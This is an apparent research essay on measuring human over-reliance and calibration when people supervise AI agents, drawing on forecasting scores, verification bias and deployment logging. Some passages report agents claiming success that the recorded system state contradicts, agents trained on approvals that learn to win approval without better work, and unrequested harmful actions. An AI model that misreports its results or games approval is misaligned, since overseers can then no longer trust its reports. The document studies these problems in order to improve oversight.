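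Miscalibration causes a loss only when it changes what the user does. For the tasks rated 0.9, the user thinks the chance of error is 10% when it is 20%. If the ratio is between 0.10 and 0.20, the user therefore accepts tasks they should check. Outside that range, both figures lead to the same decision. The other two ratings cause losses when the ratio is between 0.30 and 0.40 or between 0.50 and 0.60.

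The user does worst in the row where checking costs the least relative to an error. At that ratio, 0.15, the user should check everything, but accepts the 60 tasks rated 0.9 without checking them and misses 12 errors. The relative economic value is −0.29.

### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram, named after Allan Murphy, plots the score against the cost-loss ratio. The score is twice the average extra cost per case compared with perfect knowledge, with L set to 1. At a ratio of 0.35, the user's extra cost over 100 tasks is 27.5 − 10.5 = 17, so the height of the curve is 2 × 0.17 = 0.34.

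As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, the area under this curve is the Brier score. The score therefore summarizes costs for someone who considers every ratio from 0 to 1 equally important. For this user it is 0.202, the same as before. Recalibration lowers the curve only in the three bands described above, removing an area of 0.010, which is the user's reliability term.

If one person's curve is lower than another's at every ratio, that person's confidence is more useful whatever the costs, but the curves often cross. The timid user, who gave 0.6 to every correct task and 0.4 to every incorrect one, has a better Brier score than the user with three levels. At a ratio of 0.45, the timid user checks exactly the 30 incorrect tasks, for a total cost of 13.5, against 28.5 for the other user. But at 0.35, the timid user should check anything rated below 0.65, which is every task, and the total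 cost is 35 against 27.5. The timid user's ratings separate correct from incorrect tasks perfectly, but this doesn't help at that ratio until someone corrects the scale.

The curves for the Korean and Dublin solar flare forecasts also cross. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that Dublin's forecasts had lower costs at ratios up to about 0.30, while the Korean forecasts had lower costs at ratios above 0.50. A satellite operator with cheap protection should have preferred Dublin's forecasts, despite their worse Brier score.

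Weighting all ratios equally works badly for agents when errors are severe. A person who approves payments might have a ratio of 0.001, but ratios below 0.05 take up only a twentieth of the diagram. That person's score should come from the part of the curve near 0.001. But the score at a single ratio isn't strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. That score is useful for judging decisions, but the Brier score gives people a better reason to state exactly what they believe.

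### Relying the wrong amount, or in the wrong cases

A total cost doesn't show whether a person relied on the AI too much overall or relied on it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two sources of loss. They treat the person as choosing between their own first answer and the AI's, and compare four average payoffs:

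- The rational baseline comes from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever does better.
- The rational benchmark comes from an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice it allows.
- The mis-reliant benchmark comes from the same ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did when the two answers differed.
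- Behavioural performance is what the real person achieved.

The two losses are then

Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behavioural performance) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Measuring reliance by payoff avoids exaggerating harmless differences. If the person and the AI are equally uninformative, how often the person follows the AI doesn't affect the payoff, even if the rate is far from ideal.

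The same split works for checking. The user with 100 tasks made ten checks. An ideal checker limited to ten would check only bad work, for a total cost of 23.5: 3.5 for the checks and 20 for the bad work left unchecked. With a baseline of 30 and a benchmark of 10.5, reliance loss is 13/19.5, or 0.67, and discrimination loss is 4/19.5, or 0.21, so most of the loss comes from checking too little. The remaining 0.13 is the user's relative economic value.

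This result depends on what the ideal checker knows. If the checker knew only the user's ratings, the benchmark would be 26, and nobody limited to ten checks could do better than 27.5. Discrimination loss would be zero, and reliance loss would be 1.5/4, or 0.38.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, including one from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In that experiment, about 100 people per condition answered 20 practice questions for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 65% of the questions right, and people working alone in a pilot got 67% right. People shown the AI's answer and confidence did 20.1% better than unassisted workers, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. The original study found that explanations made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, which suggested over-reliance.

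In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for only a small part of the loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of raising or lowering their overall trust.

The benchmark was very demanding, though. All participants answered the same 20 questions, so an ideal decision-maker who learned from the data would effectively know which answers were right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their main method gives an upper bound. When they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem, discrimination loss was still the larger of the two losses.

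*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a related method to 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The payoff was the Brier score, so information value here is the same as resolution. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, people's own judgments about 15%, and the judgments they made with the AI's help about 30%. Those final judgments lost more than half of the information value in the AI's predictions, and recalibrating them couldn't have recovered it.

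### A measure based on lost rewards

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) propose a simpler measure called trust calibration distance. It is the largest total reward a series of decisions could have earned, minus the reward the team actually earned. A distance of zero means perfect calibration.

One study scored 8,619 diagnoses by 21 endoscopists, who judged lesions in colonoscopy videos before and after seeing an AI's opinion. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point.

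| Who decided | Points earned | Trust calibration distance |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 | 3,390 |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 2,316 |
| Endoscopists with the AI | 5,979 | 2,640 |

With these rewards, the distance is twice the number of wrong diagnoses, so it measures accuracy, although Henrique and Santos describe it as independent of each team member's performance. The AI working alone has a distance of 2,316 even though no trust was involved. When the doctor and the AI are both wrong, the distance counts the error as miscalibrated trust, but Guo and colleagues' benchmark would not, because neither answer was worth following.

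The distance also grows with the number of decisions. In a dataset on predicting the outcomes of speed dates, the distances for three groups were 863, 1,215 and 1,186, but the groups made different numbers of predictions. Per prediction, the distances are almost equal, at 0.36, 0.36 and 0.37.

The same paper uses contextual bandits to indicate which opinions to trust. These algorithms choose an option based on the details of each case and learn from the reward. On the colonoscopy data, the best of three algorithms scored about 7,858 points, far more than the endoscopists with the AI, but another scored only 4,380. Each video appeared about 17 times on average, so the best algorithm may partly have learned to recognise particular lesions. Nobody used its advice during a real diagnosis. The colonoscopy analysis penalised every wrong diagnosis equally, but the measure could penalise worse mistakes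 more, which would bring it closer to the cost-loss model.

### When approving nearly everything is reasonable

The cost-loss rule can justify a high approval rate, because checking for errors that are rare, minor or easy to undo may take more time than it saves. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, of which 10 are wrong. Each check takes 30 seconds, and each error loses the user 20 minutes. Checking everything takes 500 minutes, while approving everything without checking loses 200. The user should check only commands with more than a 2.5% chance of error, but may have no way to identify them.

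Some research also supports leaving part of the work unchecked. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In their analysis, the best policy was to automate those cases and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction.

People who approve nearly everything may not have weighed the costs. Under the cost-loss rule, higher stakes should make people check more. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in appropriate reliance when the stakes were higher, and people tended, if anything, to defer more to wrong advice. Incentives to make an effort change behaviour, but not always where it would help most. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants without a bonus accepted the AI's answer without trying the problem in 73% of cases where the AI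 was better than people, and in 22% of cases where people were better. A fixed bonus cut these figures to 30% and 15%, so the extra work people did themselves was mostly in cases where the AI would have done it better.

The objection also fails when a few errors are far worse than the rest. Suppose one of the agent's ten errors deletes data that takes 50 hours to replace. A user who approves everything now loses 3,180 minutes instead of 200. If the user can recognise the 50 commands that delete files or spend money, and the other nine errors are not among them, checking only those 50 reduces the total to 205 minutes.

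| | Approves everything | Checks 50 risky commands |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100% | 99.9% |
| Over-reliance, all errors | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Over-reliance, severe errors | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total cost | 3,180 minutes | 205 minutes |

Approval rates and pooled over-reliance are nearly the same for these two users, although one incurs about 15 times the cost of the other. Severe errors therefore need their own score, with their own cost-loss ratio. Averaging costs over a short record isn't enough, because a severe error that occurs once in 1,000 commands has an 82% chance of not appearing in a record of 200, and approving everything would then look like the right policy.

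Making errors reversible can change which approval policy is best. If a backup could restore the deleted data in 20 minutes, this error would be no worse than the others, and approving everything would again lead to the smallest loss. A backup can't undo a sent email or a payment, so those commands would still need a separate score.

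## Why can scores from real use mislead?

Every score described so far depends on knowing whether each piece of work was correct. In most of the experiments, researchers had an answer key or had planted the errors. In ordinary use nobody has a key, and the way people find out which work was wrong can change the scores a lot.

### Who decides whether the work was correct

A rain gauge measures rainfall independently of the forecast, but no comparable instrument measures whether an agent's work is correct. A company may count work as correct because it passed automatic tests, because a reviewer or another AI model approved it, or because nobody has complained yet. All of these methods produce errors. Meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, which CAWCR says is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. The errors in judging agents' work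 are often not that small.

Automatic tests pass a lot of code that experts would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the tests of a widely used coding benchmark. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. After allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, METR estimates that they would reject about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejections were over style and project conventions, so a user who was 95% sure that the code worked may have been right even if a maintainer would have rejected it. A company therefore has to decide what counts as "correct" before it scores anyone.

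The inconsistency was large. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

On desktop and web tasks, by contrast, scripted checks seem to fail successful runs more often than they pass unsuccessful ones. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of one agent's runs on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. Every run the scripts had passed was a real success, but among the runs they had failed, one annotator found 37 successes and another found 35. Many scripts recognised only one way of doing the task. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In most of those cases the agent had done the task, and in the rest the task was impossible. The share of wrong verdicts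 ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 22% on two others.

One benchmark can have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests fail correct code because they require details missing from the instructions, while others pass incomplete code because they barely check the requested feature. The best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, so if that estimate is right, it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

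AI judges vary even more. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared human verdicts on web-browsing agents with those of two existing AI judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and one they built themselves, the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Failures passed, 140 runs | Successes failed, 140 runs | Failures passed, 106 runs | Successes failed, 106 runs |
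|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The researchers used the 140 runs while improving the Universal Verifier, so its results on the other 106 are a better guide. Checks that read the software's own records can be more accurate than judges that look at screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a check matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while an AI judge matched 95.

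Human verdicts aren't a reliable standard either. The people who labelled the 106 runs agreed with one another only about as well as they agreed with the Universal Verifier. After they read its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had found failures the labellers missed. Some labellers may also have deferred to it, which would itself be over-reliance.

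### How wrong labels distort the acceptance table

Suppose a test labels the 100 tasks from the earlier example. It fails 10% of the correct tasks and passes 20% of the incorrect ones, regardless of what the user decided. On average, the acceptance table changes like this:

| | True correct | True incorrect | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 66 | 24 | 64.2 | 25.8 |
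| Rejected | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The agent's measured accuracy is 69%, close to the true 70%, because the two kinds of label error nearly cancel. But the user's Peirce skill score falls from 0.14 to 0.10. Random errors label some correct work as incorrect and vice versa, so people look worse at telling the two apart than they are.

A test that wrongly fails correct work distorts the over-reliance score more when the agent is accurate. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 pieces of work right, and a perfect reviewer rejects exactly the 50 errors. A test that catches every error but also fails 5% of the correct work will mark about 98 pieces as errors, 48 of which are correct. The reviewer accepted those 48, so their over-reliance appears to be 49% (48 of 98) when it is actually zero.

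Label errors can also make the user's scores look better than they should. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success when the recorded state of the system showed otherwise. AI judges often accepted these claims because they treated a confident closing message, which users also read, as evidence that the task was done. Suppose an AI judge marks as correct 12 of the 24 errors that the user accepted, and makes no other mistakes. The user's measured over-reliance then falls from 80% to 67%, and the Peirce score doubles to 0.28. Labels are safest when they come from evidence that the user didn't see.

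Delay has a similar effect. Suppose an expert examines all rejected work immediately, while errors in accepted work are found only when something breaks. If 8 of the 24 accepted errors have surfaced after a month, over-reliance is measured as 8/14, or 57%. It will rise to 80% as the others surface. Until then, every user will seem to have improved in the latest month. Analysts can avoid this false trend by waiting the same length of time before scoring each piece of work.

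### Errors that stay hidden in accepted work

Companies tend to examine the work that someone has already doubted. If a company examined only the ten rejected tasks, it would find four correct and six incorrect, but it would miss the 24 errors that the user accepted. If it then counted all the accepted work as correct, the agent would appear to be 94% accurate, and the user would appear to have zero over-reliance and a Peirce score of 0.96.

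A random audit fixes this. Suppose the company picks 15 of the 90 accepted tasks at random, examines them closely and finds four errors. Each audited task represents six accepted tasks, so the company estimates 4 × 6 = 24 accepted errors and 11 × 6 = 66 correct acceptances. Adding the ten rejected tasks restores the original table.

The estimate here exactly matches the truth, but another sample of 15 might not. Four errors in 15 tasks are compatible with anywhere from about 10 to 47 errors among the 90, which would put over-reliance between 62% and 89%. This range is wide, but it excludes the zero that the company would otherwise have reported.

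The method works only if the audited tasks are chosen at random. An auditor who chose the 15 most suspicious tasks might find eight errors, and multiplying by six would give 48, twice the true number. A company can still audit risky work more heavily if it sets each task's chance of being audited in advance. For example, it could audit every deletion and a random one in 20 of the other commands, then count each deletion once and each other audited command 20 times.

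Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy after an abnormal scan and seldom after a normal one, so many of the cancers that the scan missed go undetected. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
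|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy had cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. It lowers the estimate to 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* credits this method to Begg and Greenes. For agents, an error corresponds to a cancer, and the user's rejection corresponds to an abnormal scan.

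Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. A related bias arises when different cases get checks of different quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test for a blood clot. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. A company introduces this second bias when it has experts examine rejected work but counts accepted work as correct until someone complains.

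Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction becomes very unstable when audits find few errors. The corrected detection rate would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, with a true AUC of 0.75 and 10% of patients verified, the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A fully verified study of about 100 patients would have been as precise.

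Reviews of accurate agents will often have this problem. Suppose a company's users approve 970 of 1,000 commands, the 30 rejected commands include five errors, and the company audits 97 of the approved commands at random. Estimated over-reliance is zero if the audit finds no errors, 67% if it finds one, and 80% if it finds two. The company would need a much larger audit, or one aimed at the kinds of command most likely to go wrong.

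### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Sometimes accepted work is easier to judge than rejected work. An approved command runs and its effects can be observed, while a rejected command never runs. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where people can learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases the defendant.

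If the company knew the outcomes of only the 90 accepted tasks, it could calculate that 73% were correct, but not how well the user told good work from bad. The Peirce score would be −0.13 if all ten rejected tasks were correct and 0.29 if all ten were incorrect. The company could only report that range unless it had another way to judge the rejected work.

A randomised comparison can avoid part of the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing two groups of decision-makers without knowing what would have happened in the cases they turned down. Suppose a company randomly assigns sessions to an old or a new approval screen, and each screen handles 1,000 pieces of work.

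| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 850 |
| Accepted and incorrect | 240 | 200 |
| Accepted and correct | 660 | 650 |

Random assignment gives both screens the same mix of work, apart from chance, so the company could estimate without examining any rejections that the new screen stopped about 40 more errors and blocked about 10 more pieces of correct work. It still wouldn't know either screen's Peirce score. The method also assumes that a decision about one piece of work doesn't affect the others. Within a session it usually does, because an agent whose command is refused will try something else, which is a reason to randomise whole sessions instead of single commands.

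### When the user changes the outcome

A user who doubts an agent's work may stop it or fix it, and the final result may then be correct because of the user. Weather forecasts are different, because acting on one by carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

Suppose the user with 100 tasks inspects the ten they rated 0.5 and repairs the six that were wrong. All ten are now correct, so if an analyst scores the finished results, the user looks badly underconfident about the tasks they were right to doubt, and their AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53. Users' confidence will look worse as they get better at repairing the work they doubt.

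The outcome to score is therefore whether the work was correct as the agent first proposed it. D'Amour describes the same choice for loans, where the outcome of interest is whether the applicant would repay if given the loan, whatever the lender actually decided. For code or a document, the company can save the first version and test it later. It has to run the test because people also edit correct work to suit their taste, so an edit doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

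For some interventions, nobody can find out what would have happened. If a user stops an agent at step 8 of 20, the agent might have noticed its own mistake at step 12. Rerunning the task doesn't settle this, because the same agent under the same conditions can succeed on one run and fail on the next, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Ten reruns from the point of interruption could show that the agent had about a 70% chance of success. That estimate is useful for an average score, but it doesn't establish how the interrupted run would have ended. Reruns also can't recreate a customer's reply to an email that the user never sent. Analysts should mark such cases as unknown and show how far the score would move if they had all gone well or all gone badly.

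A user may also interrupt the agent over a smaller part of the task that can clearly be judged right or wrong. If the agent was about to delete the wrong folder, that command was wrong, whether or not the agent would have recovered and finished the task.

### Skill that comes from pooling

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The best a forecaster can do is state how often an event usually happens on each island. In their simulation, one island was warmer than the other, and the event was a temperature above zero. The forecasts for each island had no skill. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island, both the Brier skill score and a score based on the AUC indicated skill, and both scores rose as the difference between the islands' climates grew.

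A user of an agent can get the same undeserved credit. Suppose the user gives every easy task 0.95 and every hard task 0.45.

| | Tasks | Agent's accuracy | Stated confidence | AUC | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 100 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard tasks | 100 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pooled | 200 | 70% | 0.95 or 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Within each group, the user can't tell correct work from incorrect work. The pooled AUC of 0.80 comes entirely from comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and then averaging the scores, weighted by number of cases. In this example, that gives an AUC of 0.5. They also warn that when groups differ greatly, pooled scores are close to perfect for everyone, which hides the difference between good and mediocre forecasters.

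However, knowing which kinds of task an agent is more likely to fail at is a useful part of trust. People who live on an island can look up its climate, but a new user has no table of the agent's success rates and has to learn them. Lee and See would call the result functional specificity. The same kind of knowledge let Ben find more of the agent's mistakes than Ana did.

Whether the pooled or the separate score is better depends on the decision. Someone choosing which jobs to give an agent, or which to review, needs the knowledge that raises the pooled score. A reviewer who sees only database changes needs to tell one change from another, so the pooled score is misleading in that case. Pooling is also unfair when people handle different mixes of work. A colleague with the same knowledge who received only hard tasks would get an AUC of 0.5.

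Analysts can report both. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's approach, which measures how much each additional layer of information improves a forecast, applies here. Knowing the type of task gives this user a resolution of 0.0625, and their ratings add nothing beyond it. A user who could also spot faulty work among the hard tasks would gain further resolution, and their total would be the sum of the two amounts.

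### Too few errors to measure

The user with 100 tasks accepted 80% of the agent's 30 errors. Even with perfect labels, the 95% margin on that figure is about 14 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.14

This margin depends on the number of errors, not the number of tasks. Halving it would take 120 errors, and an agent that is right 95% of the time needs about 2,400 tasks to make that many. Comparing users is even harder. If one user accepted 80% of 30 errors and another accepted 60% of a different 30, the 20-point difference would have a margin of 23 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

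Reliability and resolution have a further problem in small samples, because chance pushes both of them upwards. Suppose someone rates the 100 tasks at random, using ten levels of confidence. Their true resolution is zero. But each level contains only about ten tasks, and luck alone makes the success rates differ. With K levels, the resolution to expect from random ratings is

(K − 1) × ō(1 − ō)/N = 9 × 0.21/100 = 0.019

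where ō is the base rate and N the number of tasks. That is slightly more than the 0.018 that the original user earned with real judgement. Random ratings on only three levels would produce about 0.004.

Luck also inflates reliability. A perfectly calibrated person who used the levels 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 as often as our user did could expect a reliability of (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25)/100, or about 0.006, from luck alone. The user's measured value was 0.010, so more than half of it could be noise. The Brier score doesn't have this bias because it is a plain average over the tasks.

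A simple way to check resolution is to shuffle the outcomes among the ratings many times and count how often the shuffled data have a resolution as high as the original. For calibration, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram to show how far a perfectly calibrated person's results would typically fall from it by chance.

### Errors that come in groups

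These margins are valid only if each error is a separate test of the user's judgement, and actions within a session are rarely separate. An agent that misreads the instructions at the start may make five wrong changes for the same reason, and a user who misses the misunderstanding will probably accept all five.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent cases the data are worth:

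effective number = n/[1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of errors, m is the number in each session, and r is the correlation between the user's decisions about errors in the same session. Suppose the 30 errors came from six sessions with five errors each, and r is 0.5. They then provide as much information as ten independent errors, and the margin on the 80% grows from 14 points to 25. Analysts can instead calculate the margin by resampling whole sessions rather than single actions, which accounts for the correlation without requiring an estimate of r, though six sessions are too few for this to work well.

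Meteorologists have the same difficulty because, as Hamill and Juras note, forecast errors at neighbouring places are correlated. Studies of agents have it too. METR calculated its margins of error as if each code change were independent, but several changes often addressed the same issue and only four people reviewed them, so the true margins are probably wider.

### When the agent changes

Collecting data for longer would shrink the margins if the agent stayed the same, but agents change quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. After finding the broken tasks, OpenAI withdrew that advice and reported that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if faulty tests account for part of the rise, a user whose confidence was right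 at the start of such a period and never changed would trust agents far too little by the end.

Pooling data from before and after an update can hide this, because overconfidence before the update and underconfidence after it can cancel out, just as Ana's errors on text edits and database changes canceled out.

Over-reliance can also change when users are just as careful as before, because a new version of the agent may make subtler mistakes. Developers might cause this by training agents on the work that users accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a general form of this feedback loop, in which a model's decisions affect later cases and the decision-maker learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts. In one simple example, fitting the model only to accepted cases pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed. An agent trained on approvals could similarly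 get better at winning approval without getting better at the work, and its remaining errors would be the ones users don't notice.

Scoring each version of an agent separately keeps the data current but leaves little for each version. If a user reviews 200 pieces of work a month from an agent that is right 95% of the time, about ten will be wrong. If a new version arrives every month, the margin of error on any estimate of that user's over-reliance will stay at around 25 percentage points. Combining data from many users of the same version gives a much more precise estimate for the group, but it can't show which users rely on the agent too much.

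## What would a deployment need to log?

A company can avoid many of these distortions, but only if it records certain facts while people use the agent. It can test a saved script months later, but by then it can't find out how confident the user was or what was on their screen.

### A minimal record for one case

Suppose a user asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in a customer database. The agent writes a script, runs it and reports that it has finished, and the user accepts the result. A minimal record of this case would look like this:

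| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Session and user | Session 4471, user code 83 | Margins of error that allow for errors coming in groups |
| Agent version | Model, software and settings as of 3 November | Separate scores before and after an update |
| Task type | Database change | Separate scores for easy and hard kinds of work |
| Work proposed | Saved copy of the script | Judging the agent's original work, before anyone repairs it |
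| What the user saw | The agent's summary and test results, but not the script | Telling poor judgement from missing information |
| Permission mode | Automatic approval, the company's default | Knowing whether the mode reflects the user's own choice |
| User's act and time | Accepted at 14:12, 40 seconds after the summary appeared | With the outcome: over-reliance, under-reliance, d′ and criterion |
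| Stated confidence | 0.9, given just after accepting | With the outcome: Brier score, reliability, resolution and AUC |
| Outcome, source and date | Incorrect (the script merged two customers with the same name); expert audit, 17 November | Every score; the date shows how long errors had to surface |
| Severity | 7 out of 10 | Costs, and a separate score for severe errors |
| Chance of audit | 1 in 50 | Weights that make the audited cases represent all the work |

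This is a case of over-reliance. It had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so it represents about 50 pieces of work.

The severity rating follows a scale that Anthropic uses. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

Several of the fields help explain a score. In the example, the agent's summary may have contained no hint that two customers shared a name. If so, training the user to read summaries more carefully wouldn't have helped, but showing them a list of the merged customers might have.

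The log also needs an entry when the user does nothing. A user who never opens the agent's report may still be relying on the agent's work, but a log of clicks would not record that.

### What current data leave out

Companies already collect parts of this record. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. New Claude Code users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

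Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures show only how reliance changes. Like the 97% approval rate, they can't show whether reliance is calibrated, because the study didn't establish which turns were going wrong.

Users' reasons for interrupting an agent don't establish whether its work was incorrect. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone. An analyst who counted every interruption as a rejection of incorrect work would often be wrong.

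The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous too. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been adjusting it to their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average rate of automatic approval among those who stayed.

Anthropic also can't reliably link separate requests from customers' agents into sessions, so it can't see how one action fitted into a longer task. A person may have reviewed the result later without leaving any trace in the data.

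A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), adds a measure of success. Researchers had Claude read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, rate each user's expertise at the task, and judge whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as a "verified success" if it also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type and value of the work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%.

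The study links some user behaviour to success, because its expertise rating depends partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on who corrected whom. But it doesn't report whether users approved correct actions and rejected incorrect ones. The success labels depend partly on the user's opinion, so an overconfident user who praises faulty code can make a session look successful. Anthropic suggests that managers may have scored well partly because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. The expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the success labels, so a smooth session may also have made its user look more expert. Anthropic did not observe whether people later used the code or threw it away.

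In a third analysis, Anthropic used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher for severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own approval modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they did. An analyst also can't convert these percentages into rates for ordinary use without knowing each session's chance of being flagged.

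### When approvals become automatic

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an earlier default in which Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command. On 14 August 2026, automatic approval became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. Under automatic approval, an automated check examines each action and either lets it run or blocks it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

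Most individual approvals therefore disappear from the log. The remaining ones come from users who chose manual approval and from sessions in which the check repeatedly flagged actions, so their approval rate isn't comparable with the earlier 97%. A record of the permission mode should also include users' standing rules. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as permissive.

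Without individual approvals, analysts have to infer trust from the mode people choose, the tasks they delegate and the work they review afterwards. The mode is evidence only if the user chose it. Before August, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, which suggested trust. Now it is on by default, so leaving it on may mean only that the user has never opened the settings, while turning it off suggests distrust. Garner Health, for example, used a central setting to make automatic approval the default for all 550 of its employees. Its logs would record 550 people using it, though most of them may never have made a decision about it.

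The tasks people delegate are also informative. A user who gives the agent text edits but keeps the payment code trusts it with some tasks and not others, which Lee and See call functional specificity. To check whether that caution is justified, the company would have to run the agent on some of the tasks people kept, in a test copy of the system. The amount of work people delegate at once is harder to interpret. In the expertise study, an expert's typical prompt set off about 12 actions and a novice's about five, which could reflect clearer instructions as easily as greater trust.

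Reviews of finished work are probably the best replacement for approvals. Suppose a user completes 200 tasks with automatic approval, and 20 of the results contain errors. The user closely reviews 60 results, including 12 of the faulty ones. They have reviewed 60% of the faulty results and 27% of the correct ones, which gives a Peirce skill score of 0.33. This score measures how well the user chooses which results to review, and the number of those 12 faulty results they recognize as faulty measures how well they spot errors.

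Automatic approval also means that users rely on the agent and the automated check together, so they may reasonably be more confident than the agent alone would justify. The log should record what the check blocked, so that analysts can score users' confidence against the work it let through.

### A sampling plan

Auditing every piece of work would usually cost too much. To estimate how many random audits it needs, a company can divide the number of errors it wants to study by the error rate. If 3% of the work is incorrect, 1,000 random audits will find about 30 errors on average, though the count could easily be 20 or 40 by chance. With 30 errors, an over-reliance of 80% has the 14-point margin calculated earlier. Reducing that margin to ten points would take about 2,050 audits, and reducing it to five would take about 8,200.

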